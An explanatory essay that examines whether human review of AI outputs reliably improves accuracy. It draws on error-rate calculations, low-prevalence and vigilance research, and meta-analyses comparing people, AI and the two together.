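# Whether human oversight is the decisive safeguard for accuracy and trust in AI systems

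## What human oversight is and what would make it decisive

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people assigned by an organisation monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce harm. In its most familiar form, the human in the loop, a person must approve, correct or reject an AI output before it takes effect. Companies, governments and professional bodies often cite this arrangement as the reason people can rely on AI. Google Workspace, Google's office software, tells customers that keeping a person in the loop "ensures the AI is always steered by expert judgment". A writer in ABA Banking Journal (2025), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, says that "there must be expert review" to avoid AI mistakes, and that another AI cannot provide it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires anyone who uses the company's models for high-risk advice or decisions, such as a diagnosis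 or a loan refusal, to have a qualified person review the output first. The EU's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for a first group of high-risk systems in December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

An ordinary case of human oversight is a clerk approving a letter that a machine drafted. The UK's Department for Education receives about 1,000 queries a month that need a reply. To use its *Correspondence Drafter*, which the department described publicly in December 2025, a staff member pastes in the incoming email. The tool searches the department's briefing packs for relevant passages, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o turns them into a reply. The staff member reads the draft, edits or rewrites it, copies it into a new email and checks it again before sending it. The department expects the finished tool to handle about 800 of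 the 1,000 queries and to cut average drafting time from about 30 minutes to one. It doesn't estimate how long the checking will take. That time matters because a clerk who hasn't spent half an hour learning what is in the briefing packs may have to consult them to find out whether the draft is right.

The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, has tried a similar tool with 30 users. In its account of the *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, it wrote that the risk of the AI inventing things "has been mitigated by human accuracy and quality checks". Whether such checks control the risk depends on what the person checking can see and do, and on how often they catch the AI's errors. The common and sensible-sounding argument that the risk is under control because a person looks at everything leaves out these conditions.

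### Monitoring, intervening and reducing harm

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), by 20 researchers from computer science, psychology, law and related fields, gives a testable definition of human oversight as a deliberate activity whose goal is to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure, so someone who merely happens to see the output doesn't count. In practice, organisations often leave this vague. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, complains that most new AI governance requires a competent, trained person with authority, but nobody says who that person is.

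An overseer has two tasks, monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional standard. It succeeds only if the overseer receives the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervening means acting on the findings by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone senior, or having the system retrained. To intervene, the overseer needs permission, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible in the time available.

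Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is a stricter standard than counting interventions. A clerk who polishes the wording of 50 letters but lets one wrong school admissions deadline through has intervened 50 times and prevented very little harm.

One of their worked examples is a head scan. A hospital uses an AI tool to look for acute bleeding in CT images, which are cross-sectional X-rays. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist writes the report. The risks include a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and treatment that the patient did not need. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often takes at least three layers of people:

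- In the **real-time** layer, the reporting radiologist compares the tool's output with the image and the patient's history, and overrides the tool where they disagree.
- In the **systemic** layer, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers look at many cases together, typically every week or month. They search for patterns that no single scan would reveal, such as worse performance in one group of patients, and they can restrict the tool, suspend it or have it retrained.
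- In the **compliance** layer, compliance officers and regulators compare the evidence with device law and contracts. They can order changes or withdraw approval.

The layers describe roles, and one person may fill several. The radiologist who uses the tool to read a scan also oversees it in real time, and can report a recurring mistake to the systemic layer. The clerk in the letter office is in a similar position. The clerk can correct today's letter, but fixing whatever made the draft wrong is probably someone else's job.

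The aims of oversight also differ in how demanding they are. The least demanding aim that Gaube and colleagues distinguish is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. If a patient moved during the scan and the image is too blurred for the tool, the radiologist reads it unaided. Handover requires that somebody know the limit has been reached, and that the person taking over understand the situation well enough to carry on. Error detection is harder because the tool returns a confident answer and the radiologist must notice that it is wrong. The most demanding aim is synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The radiologist then has to reject the tool's mistakes and also accept its correct answers, including those that contradict their own first impression. If they overrule a correct flag, they add an error that the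 tool did not make. An organisation that promises synergy but staffs for handover cannot deliver what it promised.

### Approving, supervising and auditing

What a person can prevent depends heavily on when they act. Someone who approves each output can stop a letter or report before it takes effect. Someone who supervises a running system lets it act without waiting for permission and steps in when something looks wrong. An auditor examines outputs afterwards, too late to stop them, but can still correct the record, compensate people and change the system.

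Many organisations combine these forms of oversight. Anthropic requires approval for high-risk advice, but for AI that controls potentially dangerous equipment it asks for supervision by a qualified person who can observe the machine and stop it at any moment, plus safety limits that do not depend on the AI model. The Crown Prosecution Service has staff review every letter and conducts regular audits. An article in ABA Banking Journal describes a hypothetical bank that could process every credit card application automatically, with a person stepping in above certain risk thresholds or checking a sample.

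The terms are less settled than the practice. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures. They use "oversight" mainly for review after the fact and for the work of governing bodies. They admit that the boundary can move. An inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of a production line exercises control if considered part of the line, but oversight if the line is considered a separate system. Gaube and colleagues use "human oversight" for all of it, which is more convenient as long as one specifies which form is meant each time.

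Regulators disagree about which form of oversight matters most. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, concentrates on real-time oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because a person can then still intervene before anyone is hurt. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, regard checks on individual outputs as an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* in the trade publication Risk.net. They want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process. Both positions seem defensible, because only a check at the right moment can stop a particular bad output, but that check doesn't fix the cause of repeated errors.

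### Accuracy, trust and trustworthiness

People who defend human oversight can have different benefits in mind. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes risk reduction as the main objective and lists improved accuracy, trustworthiness and actual trust among other possible objectives. Accuracy concerns how many outputs are right. For a system with a reviewer, the useful figure is the remaining error rate, the share of outputs still wrong after review. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves to be relied on, which depends on its accuracy, fairness and security, and on whether people can get mistakes corrected. Trust is people's willingness to rely on the system, whether or not it is trustworthy.

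Accuracy and trust can change independently. If the ministry printed "checked by a member of staff" at the foot of every letter, trust might rise with no change in the number of wrong letters. The EDPS warns that organisations and the public may assume that human operators will inevitably catch whatever goes wrong, and rely on the system more than they should. Readers also want more than accuracy from a letter. A digital safety campaigner quoted in Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails* objected that the tool cannot supply the nuance and sensitivity that a reply to a human being needs. A draft could lack both even if every fact were correct.

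Some errors also start before the reviewer sees anything. Data governance is the set of rules, roles and checks that determine where data comes from, who may use it, how good it is and who must fix it. In the letter office, the policy teams maintain the briefing packs that the tool uses for its answers. If a pack is out of date, a draft can match it perfectly and still be wrong, and a clerk who checks the draft against the pack won't find the error.

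The ministry listed its tool as a pilot, meaning a limited trial, when it had loaded four briefing documents and planned for about 400. Production is routine use at full volume, with someone answerable for the results. Some advocates say human oversight also helps tools move from pilot to production. Wang (2026), in *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one*, says it enables AI to scale.

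### Three meanings of "decisive"

Gaube and colleagues observe that people increasingly regard human oversight as a critical "and perhaps final" safeguard. A safeguard can be decisive by being necessary, by being sufficient, or by contributing more than anything else, and evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A safeguard can also be decisive for trust without being decisive for accuracy. If the public refused to accept letters that no human had read, the clerk would be necessary for trust even if the clerk caught hardly any errors.

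**Necessary** means that the system fails without human oversight. An article in ABA Banking Journal makes this kind of claim. Good evidence for it would come from running the same system with and without the human check, and finding that harm was unacceptable without it and that no substitute, such as an automated test or better source documents, brought the harm back down. A legal requirement would not count as evidence, since a law can make a check compulsory without making it useful. A system that runs safely with nobody checking its outputs would count against the claim. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pump controllers, which work too fast for any human to oversee and whose limits engineers set in advance. This example shows that a person need not approve each output of every automated system, but people still had to design the limits, and it tells us little about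 systems whose possible failures nobody can list beforehand.

**Sufficient** means that with human oversight in place, the system is safe. Google's word "ensures" suggests this view, as does the prosecutors' "has been mitigated". Others accept only that oversight is necessary. Sandle (2026), in *Checking, checking*, calls human involvement "sensible and necessary" but warns organisations against treating it as a guaranteed safeguard, and the EDPS likewise denies that adding a human by itself ensures better outcomes.

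A more careful version of the sufficiency claim says that oversight is enough only if the human meets certain conditions. For Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective if and only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (a person too bored to pay attention lacks it) and intentions that fit the role. ICO's *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, similarly lists knowledge, experience, authority and independence. These conditions are useful for design, but they can make the claim impossible to test, because any missed error can be blamed on the reviewer's insufficient knowledge. The EDPS goes further and defines "effective" oversight as involvement that has a positive impact on outcomes, so by definition effective oversight could never fail. A fair test requires describing the arrangement first (who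 reviews, with what training, in how much time) and measuring the errors afterwards.

Evidence that human oversight is sufficient would be an error rate after review that stays below a limit the organisation set in advance, under ordinary workloads and preferably also when the AI is performing badly. If qualified reviewers with time and authority still let harmful errors through at a rate above that limit, that would be evidence against it. Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation*, a review is complete when a responsible person confirms that the output is correct and appropriate, and is willing to stand behind it. A log of such confirmations is useful for establishing who is accountable, but it is not evidence either way about sufficiency, because a confirmed output can still be wrong.

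**Largest contributor** means that human oversight removes more error than any other measure. This is perhaps the most natural reading of "decisive", and the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing, on a single system, how much error is removed by the human check and by a better model, cleaner data, automated tests or a narrower range of tasks, ideally at similar cost. A before-and-after study of the human check alone could show that it helps, but not whether it helps more than the alternatives would.

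The comparison also depends on the order in which an organisation adopts its measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of the ministry's 800 monthly letters would go out wrong without either measure. Clerks alone would catch 50 of them and updated briefing packs alone would prevent 50, with 30 letters counted in both groups. Together the two measures remove 70 errors, but whichever is adopted first gets credit for 50 and the other for only 20. A study that adds human review to a badly maintained system will therefore tend to overstate the value of review, while one that adds it to a well-maintained system may make it look almost unnecessary.

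## How to calculate what a human check adds

A reviewer can remove errors by correcting wrong outputs, and add errors by changing right outputs into wrong ones. People who cite a human check as a safeguard usually think only of the corrections. Three rates are enough to calculate the net effect. The AI's error rate, e, is the share of its outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. The false-correction rate, f, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones.

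The errors left after review are the AI errors that the reviewer missed, e(1 − d), plus the right outputs that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − e)f:

remaining error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate would be e. Review lowers it only when e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f, meaning that the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use the same formula without the second term. In their model, a reviewer may overlook an AI error but never changes a right answer to a wrong one, so a check can't reduce accuracy. Real reviewers do sometimes overrule right answers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where an AI read mammograms before a radiologist did, the radiologists missed cancers in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of the 45, the radiologist had dismissed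 a correct flag from the AI.

### The same reviewer with two different AIs

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of an AI's errors but makes 3% of its correct outputs wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong 20% of the time and 1,000 from one that is wrong 2% of the time.

| Per 1,000 outputs | AI wrong 20% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 200 | 20 |
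| AI errors put right | 120 | 12 |
| AI errors missed | 80 | 8 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 24 | 29.4 |
| Wrong after review | 104 (10.4%) | 37.4 (3.74%) |

Review cuts the weaker AI's error rate nearly in half but nearly doubles the better AI's. The reviewer is no worse in the second case, but has 980 right outputs to spoil and only 20 wrong ones to fix. For review to help there, f would have to be below 0.012 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.2%. With the same reviewer, review helps only if the AI's error rate is above f ÷ (d + f), which here is about 4.8%.

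A catch rate of 60% may be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them. If d is 30% and f is still 3%, review improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 9% of the time.

### Why reviewers miss more when errors are rare

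The calculation assumed that d and f stay the same as the AI improves. This is probably wrong, because people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when one in two images contained a target, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

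Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory differs from a clinic in more than how common cancer is. But as Evans and colleagues point out, one would expect radiologists to try harder with what they take to be real patients.

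The effect appears across many search tasks. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were much more likely to answer "nothing there" when targets were rare, with no reliable difference between professionals and novices. They also give two reasons to expect a smaller effect at work than in the laboratory. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which may reflect publication bias. The effect was also larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, and few reviewers of AI outputs get that feedback.

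Most of this research concerns images, so applying it to clerks checking letters takes a further inference. The more direct evidence is limited but consistent with it. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people in one experiment caught more failures of an automated system when it failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions with tools. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects that gave no outward sign when the agent had just visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when it had done one task correctly since the failure. The numbers are too small to establish the size of the effect, but they suggest that even a short run of good outputs can make a reviewer less vigilant.

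Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that letting people correct their answers readily reduced the misses, so some may be hasty responses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute them mainly to drifting attention. Incentives could add to either problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if an employer pays reviewers only for the accuracy of the final output, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer, because a reviewer who does nothing already looks nearly perfect.

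A checker's accuracy can also fall the longer they watch. In 1948 Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for brief, occasional signals detected fewer of them as the watch went on, with a robust drop after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove this decrement, while urging people to pay attention did nothing. The finding probably applies better to someone supervising a running system than to a clerk approving letters. Donald Broadbent, another early researcher, concluded that detections don't decline when the signal stays in view, and a wrong date in a letter stays on the screen. The low-prevalence effect could still affect the clerk, because it occurs even when people can look for as long as they like.

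### Why catching more errors means more false alarms

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, explains how d and f are connected. Each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who intervenes when suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some errors look fine and some correct statements look odd. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is where they put the threshold. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

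Lowering the threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms. The table shows what happens if the reviewer from the earlier example moves the threshold without getting better at telling wrong from right. It uses the standard version of the theory, with two bell curves of equal width.

| Reviewer's threshold | d | f | Errors left if e = 20% | Errors left if e = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
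| Intervenes readily | 80% | 9.8% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| As before | 60% | 3% | 10.4% | 3.7% |
| Intervenes reluctantly | 42% | 1% | 12.3% | 2.1% |
| Hardly ever intervenes | 23% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 1.7% |

When the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the most accurate of these thresholds lets through more than three-quarters of the AI's errors. So a reviewer who has learned that the drafts are nearly always right, and rarely changes them, may be minimising the total number of errors. Evans and colleagues similarly call the low-prevalence effect probably adaptive in most circumstances, though perhaps not in cancer screening.

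The experiments fit this picture fairly well. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity moved people's thresholds a lot but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people who were falsely told they were performing badly raised more false alarms, but their sensitivity didn't change. Telling reviewers to be more careful may therefore only move them up the table. To catch more errors without spoiling more right outputs, they need to get better at telling the two apart, for example through better information, more time or more expertise.

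One qualification in favour of human review is that a false alarm doesn't always lead to a false correction. A radiologist who dismisses a correct AI flag changes the result, but a clerk who doubts a correct sentence can look it up and leave it alone, losing only a few minutes. Where reviewers can quickly check their suspicions, f can stay low even if they have many.

### What a second reviewer adds

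If one reviewer misses 40% of AI errors, a second reviewer with the same miss rate might reduce the share that gets past both to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. This requires the two to miss errors independently, meaning the second is just as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other. If both miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and the share stays at 40%.

Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose that neither reviewer can see a fifth of the AI's errors, and that each misses a random quarter of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 40%, but 25% now get past both. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tested how random misses are by showing people the same displays twice. When the target letter was clear, misses were close to random, so a second look helped a lot. When the letter was faint against a noisy background, people often missed the same one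 again. Similarly, two clerks who rely on the same outdated briefing pack will both miss its errors.

An AI and its human reviewer can share blind spots too. In the mammogram study, the AI also missed 32 (71%) of the 45 cancers that the radiologists missed. It presumably missed a smaller share of all cancers, since a tool that missed 71% of them would hardly be worth testing, so the AI and the radiologists probably tended to miss the same ones. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) identifies correlated failure as the most dangerous case, for instance when people defer uncritically to wrong AI outputs, and argues that evaluators should measure the correlation directly. Different AI reviewers share only some of their blind spots. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single AI system caught 71, and all the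 systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

A second reviewer can also make correct outputs wrong. If either reviewer's objection is enough to change the output, and they make false corrections independently, f rises from 3% to 5.9%. For the AI that is wrong 20% of the time, adding the second reviewer still lowers the remaining error rate, from 10.4% to 7.9%. For the AI that is wrong 2% of the time, it raises the rate from 3.7% to 6.1%. Requiring both reviewers to object before anything changes would instead lower that second AI's rate to 1.4%, but the reviewers would catch only 36% of its errors.

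### When some errors matter more than others

The calculation so far gives every error equal weight, which organisations rarely do. With the better AI, the reviewer corrected 12 outputs per 1,000 and introduced errors into about 29. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the check was still worth having if the errors it removed were, on average, more than about two and a half times as harmful as those it introduced.

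The average doesn't show which errors a reviewer catches, though, and some errors may do far more harm than others. If a minor error does one unit of harm, a letter that gives a parent the wrong deadline for a school application might do 50. Suppose two of the 20 wrong letters have this problem, and every false correction is a minor error. A reviewer with a 60% catch rate could catch both wrong deadlines and ten minor errors, preventing 110 units of harm and adding 29, or catch 12 minor errors and neither deadline, preventing 12 units and still adding 29.

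Reviewers may not catch the most serious errors first, since these may also be the least familiar. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

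The calculation should also include the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each further minute has the same chance of revealing an error not yet found. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to repair, but ten hours to clear up if the reviewer misses it. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. If clearing up takes a hundred hours, the threshold falls below 0.1%. The model somewhat overstates the benefit of checking because it leaves out false corrections, but it shows why checking can make sense even for a very accurate AI when the stakes are high enough.

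### Measuring d and f

To measure its own rates, an organisation has to keep both the AI's original output and the final version, and have someone independently establish whether each was right. The sample must include outputs that the reviewer left alone, because those contain the missed errors. The rate d is the share of all wrong outputs that became right, and f is the share of all right outputs that became wrong. Lijo recommends that auditors judge the finished work without knowing how it was produced. They also need better evidence than the reviewer had, or they will repeat the reviewer's mistakes.

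A log of how often reviewers change outputs can't replace this calculation, because it doesn't show whether the changes were correct. In the two worked cases, the reviewer changed 14.4% and 4.1% of outputs. Most of the changes corrected errors in the first case and introduced them in the second.

Rare errors also make the catch rate slow to measure. A thousand outputs from the better AI contain only 20 errors, and if the reviewer catches 12 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 92 errors, or 4,600 outputs. At the 800 letters a month that the Department for Education expects its tool to handle, that is nearly six months of auditing every letter. Planting known errors is faster, but if testers plant so many that errors become common, reviewers will be more alert than they are on the job, and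 the test will overstate their catch rate. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues caught 88% of cancers when half the test cases had cancer, but only 70% in the clinic.

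## Comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together

Researchers can measure the net effect of a human check without knowing d or f. They give the same task to people alone, to an AI alone and to people working with the AI, and compare the scores. The result is augmentation if people do better with the AI than without it, and synergy if they also do better than the AI alone.

An employer deciding whether to give staff an AI tool mainly needs to know about augmentation, which means people doing better with the AI than they do alone. But an organisation that cites a human check as its safeguard is claiming that people make the AI's work more accurate. Augmentation is no evidence for that claim, which has to be tested by comparing people and AI together with the AI alone.

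### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They accepted only experiments that reported all three scores. Because some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, they converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary):

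g = J × (mean score together − mean score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

J corrects for small samples and is roughly 1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. With 40 participants it is 0.98, so the correction is usually small. The baseline for augmentation is people alone, while the baseline for synergy is whichever of people alone or the AI alone had the better average in that experiment.

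Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation, meaning that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). They found no synergy, because people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, about 74% of people with AI did better than the average person without it, but only about 41% beat the average of whichever partner was better alone.

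Hedges' g doesn't measure how many errors people added. A g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 percentage points if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 4.6 if the standard deviation is 20. The synergy results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of that variation came from something other than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. They found no sign that publication bias explains the lack of synergy, but there were signs of it in the augmentation results, so the 0.64 may be somewhat too high.

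### Bird images and hotel reviews

When people working alone were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

In one study, participants classified images of birds in one task and decided whether hotel reviews were fake in another. When working with the AI, they saw its prediction for each case and sometimes a description of how accurate it was on cases of that type. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People alone were right 81% of the time on the birds but only 55% on the reviews, where random guessing would have given 50%. Together, they were right 90% of the time on the birds, more often than either alone, and 69% of the time on the reviews, less often than the AI alone.

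| Per 100 cases | Bird images | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone: wrong | 27 | 27 |
| People alone: wrong | 19 | 45 |
| Together: wrong | 10 | 31 |
| Net effect of adding people to the AI | 17 fewer errors | 4 more errors |
| Net effect of adding the AI to people | 9 fewer errors | 14 fewer errors |

People did better with the AI than without it on both tasks, and the improvement was larger on the hotel reviews. But on the reviews, the AI alone did better than people and AI together, which a comparison of only people with and without the AI would not show.

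These totals limit the possible values of d and f but don't determine them. On the birds, participants must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, a catch rate of 63%, and more if they also changed some of its right answers to wrong ones. On the hotel reviews, if they corrected nine of the AI's 27 errors, they must also have changed 13 of its 73 right answers to wrong ones, a false-correction rate of about 18%.

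People who followed the AI 78% of the time and their own judgement otherwise, with no idea which was right, would also be expected to produce the hotel result, because mixing two sources at random gives an accuracy between the two. To reach 90% on the birds, participants had to know, at least some of the time, whether to believe the AI or themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI on it. They offer this as a hypothesis because they compared different experiments and didn't vary people's skill themselves.

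If this is right, a reviewer's value depends less on the AI's error rate than on whether the reviewer could have done the task better than the AI. That would complicate the usual case for human oversight, because organisations often adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff.

The kind of task also made a statistically significant difference. When people chose between fixed options, g was −0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, g was +0.19, but this could be due to chance, since there were only 34 comparisons and the confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. The clerk in the letter office does both kinds of task, creating when rewriting a draft and deciding when approving it. The clerk acts as a safeguard by approving drafts, so the figure for decisions, −0.27, is probably more relevant.

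In more than 95% of the human–AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a human in the loop does. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to synergy. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was g = 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, too wide to support a conclusion.

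### Professionals with a chatbot

Most of these experiments tested AI that classifies or predicts, rather than AI that writes. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. The participants did tasks typical of their own profession, such as interpreting a statistical test or evaluating contracts, and experienced people in the same field graded the results out of seven. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, the graders also marked answers the models had produced alone.

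On those tasks, unaided people averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. The grades of models working alone rose with the amount of computation used to train them, from around 3.5 for the weakest to more than 6 for the strongest. People using the models scored near 4.35 whichever model they had, so they did better than the weakest models alone but much worse than the strongest.

The grades for models alone are based on only 109 answers from 11 models, about ten each, so any one model's grade is uncertain. The difference between the two trends is more certain. For models alone, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a rise of about half a point. For people with AI, the estimated change was close to zero, and its margin of error includes a rise of about a quarter of a point but not half a point.

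Merali concludes that participants "actively degrade" the work of the strongest models. But the participants wrote the work themselves with a chatbot's help and weren't asked to find mistakes in its finished answer, so this isn't strong evidence against human checks. They consulted the chatbot as much as they liked, and on average rated their use of it at 3.59 out of 5. A consultant who asked the model for a few ideas and wrote the rest never saw the answer that would have earned a 6, and so can't have made it worse.

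The payment scheme suggests that some participants misjudged quality. They earned $30 instead of $15 for a task graded 5 or higher, so people with the best models could probably have earned the bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Many either didn't obtain such an answer or didn't recognise how good it was. The flat fee per task also rewarded speed, and a 7 paid no more than a 5. These incentives may explain why people didn't aim for the top grade, but not why their average stayed below 5.

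The tasks were also short, averaging about 26 minutes, and participants had a text chatbot with few tools. In a project lasting weeks, a person's knowledge of the client might add more, while a model with better tools might need less help. Testing whether reviewers degrade good work would require giving them finished AI answers and grading each one before and after the review. The experiment did show that a better model doesn't automatically produce better work when a person decides how to use it.

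### Comparisons from 2026

The 2024 meta-analysis showed no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, which suggested that the lack of synergy might be limited to older AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and found much the same overall pattern as in 2024. It covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was g = 0.53 and synergy was g = −0.35. Synergy was still negative, at −0.20, when eight outlying experiments were left out.

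Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The other 88% can show whether AI helps people, but not whether people improve on the AI. The synergy figure therefore comes from a small and possibly unusual group of experiments. For this update, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

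Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of the task had better results on both measures. This fits the idea that each should do what it does best, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

Some recent experiments do find synergy. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people who could chat with GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored only 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't simply copying it.

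This is an exception to the pattern that people make a stronger AI worse, plausibly because participants could question the AI, give it more information and work through a problem with it. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received a fixed AI recommendation with an explanation and couldn't reply. On average, people with this advice still beat both people alone and the AI alone. But on every question that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people who hadn't seen its advice.

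This second result seems more relevant to a person who approves finished outputs. Because people saw the AI's answer first, they caught errors at a rate below the accuracy they would have achieved unaided, though they still corrected some errors that the AI alone would have let through.

On about 9% of questions, participants were right alone but wrong with GPT-4o, and in most of those cases the AI's advice had been correct. Skill at the task was only moderately related to skill at working with the AI (correlation 0.34). People whose messages showed more awareness of what the AI knew tended to do better with it. An organisation that picks reviewers purely for their expertise may therefore overlook how well they work with AI, although this finding comes from observing people, not from training them.

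*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) also reports a positive result, this time in creative work. Groups that mixed people and AI agents averaged 87.8 on the study's similarity score, while groups that mixed two different models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 72.8. The people contributed something that a second model did not. This benefit may not carry over to oversight, because a creative search rewards a group for finding one good idea, while a reviewer has to avoid letting through a bad one.

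The evidence from medicine is less clear. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) asked nine primary care doctors to write plans for 200 fictional patients. The doctors then saw recommendations from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their plans. The share of plans that followed a standard clinical reference work rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The revisions raised the grades of 51 plans and lowered those of six.

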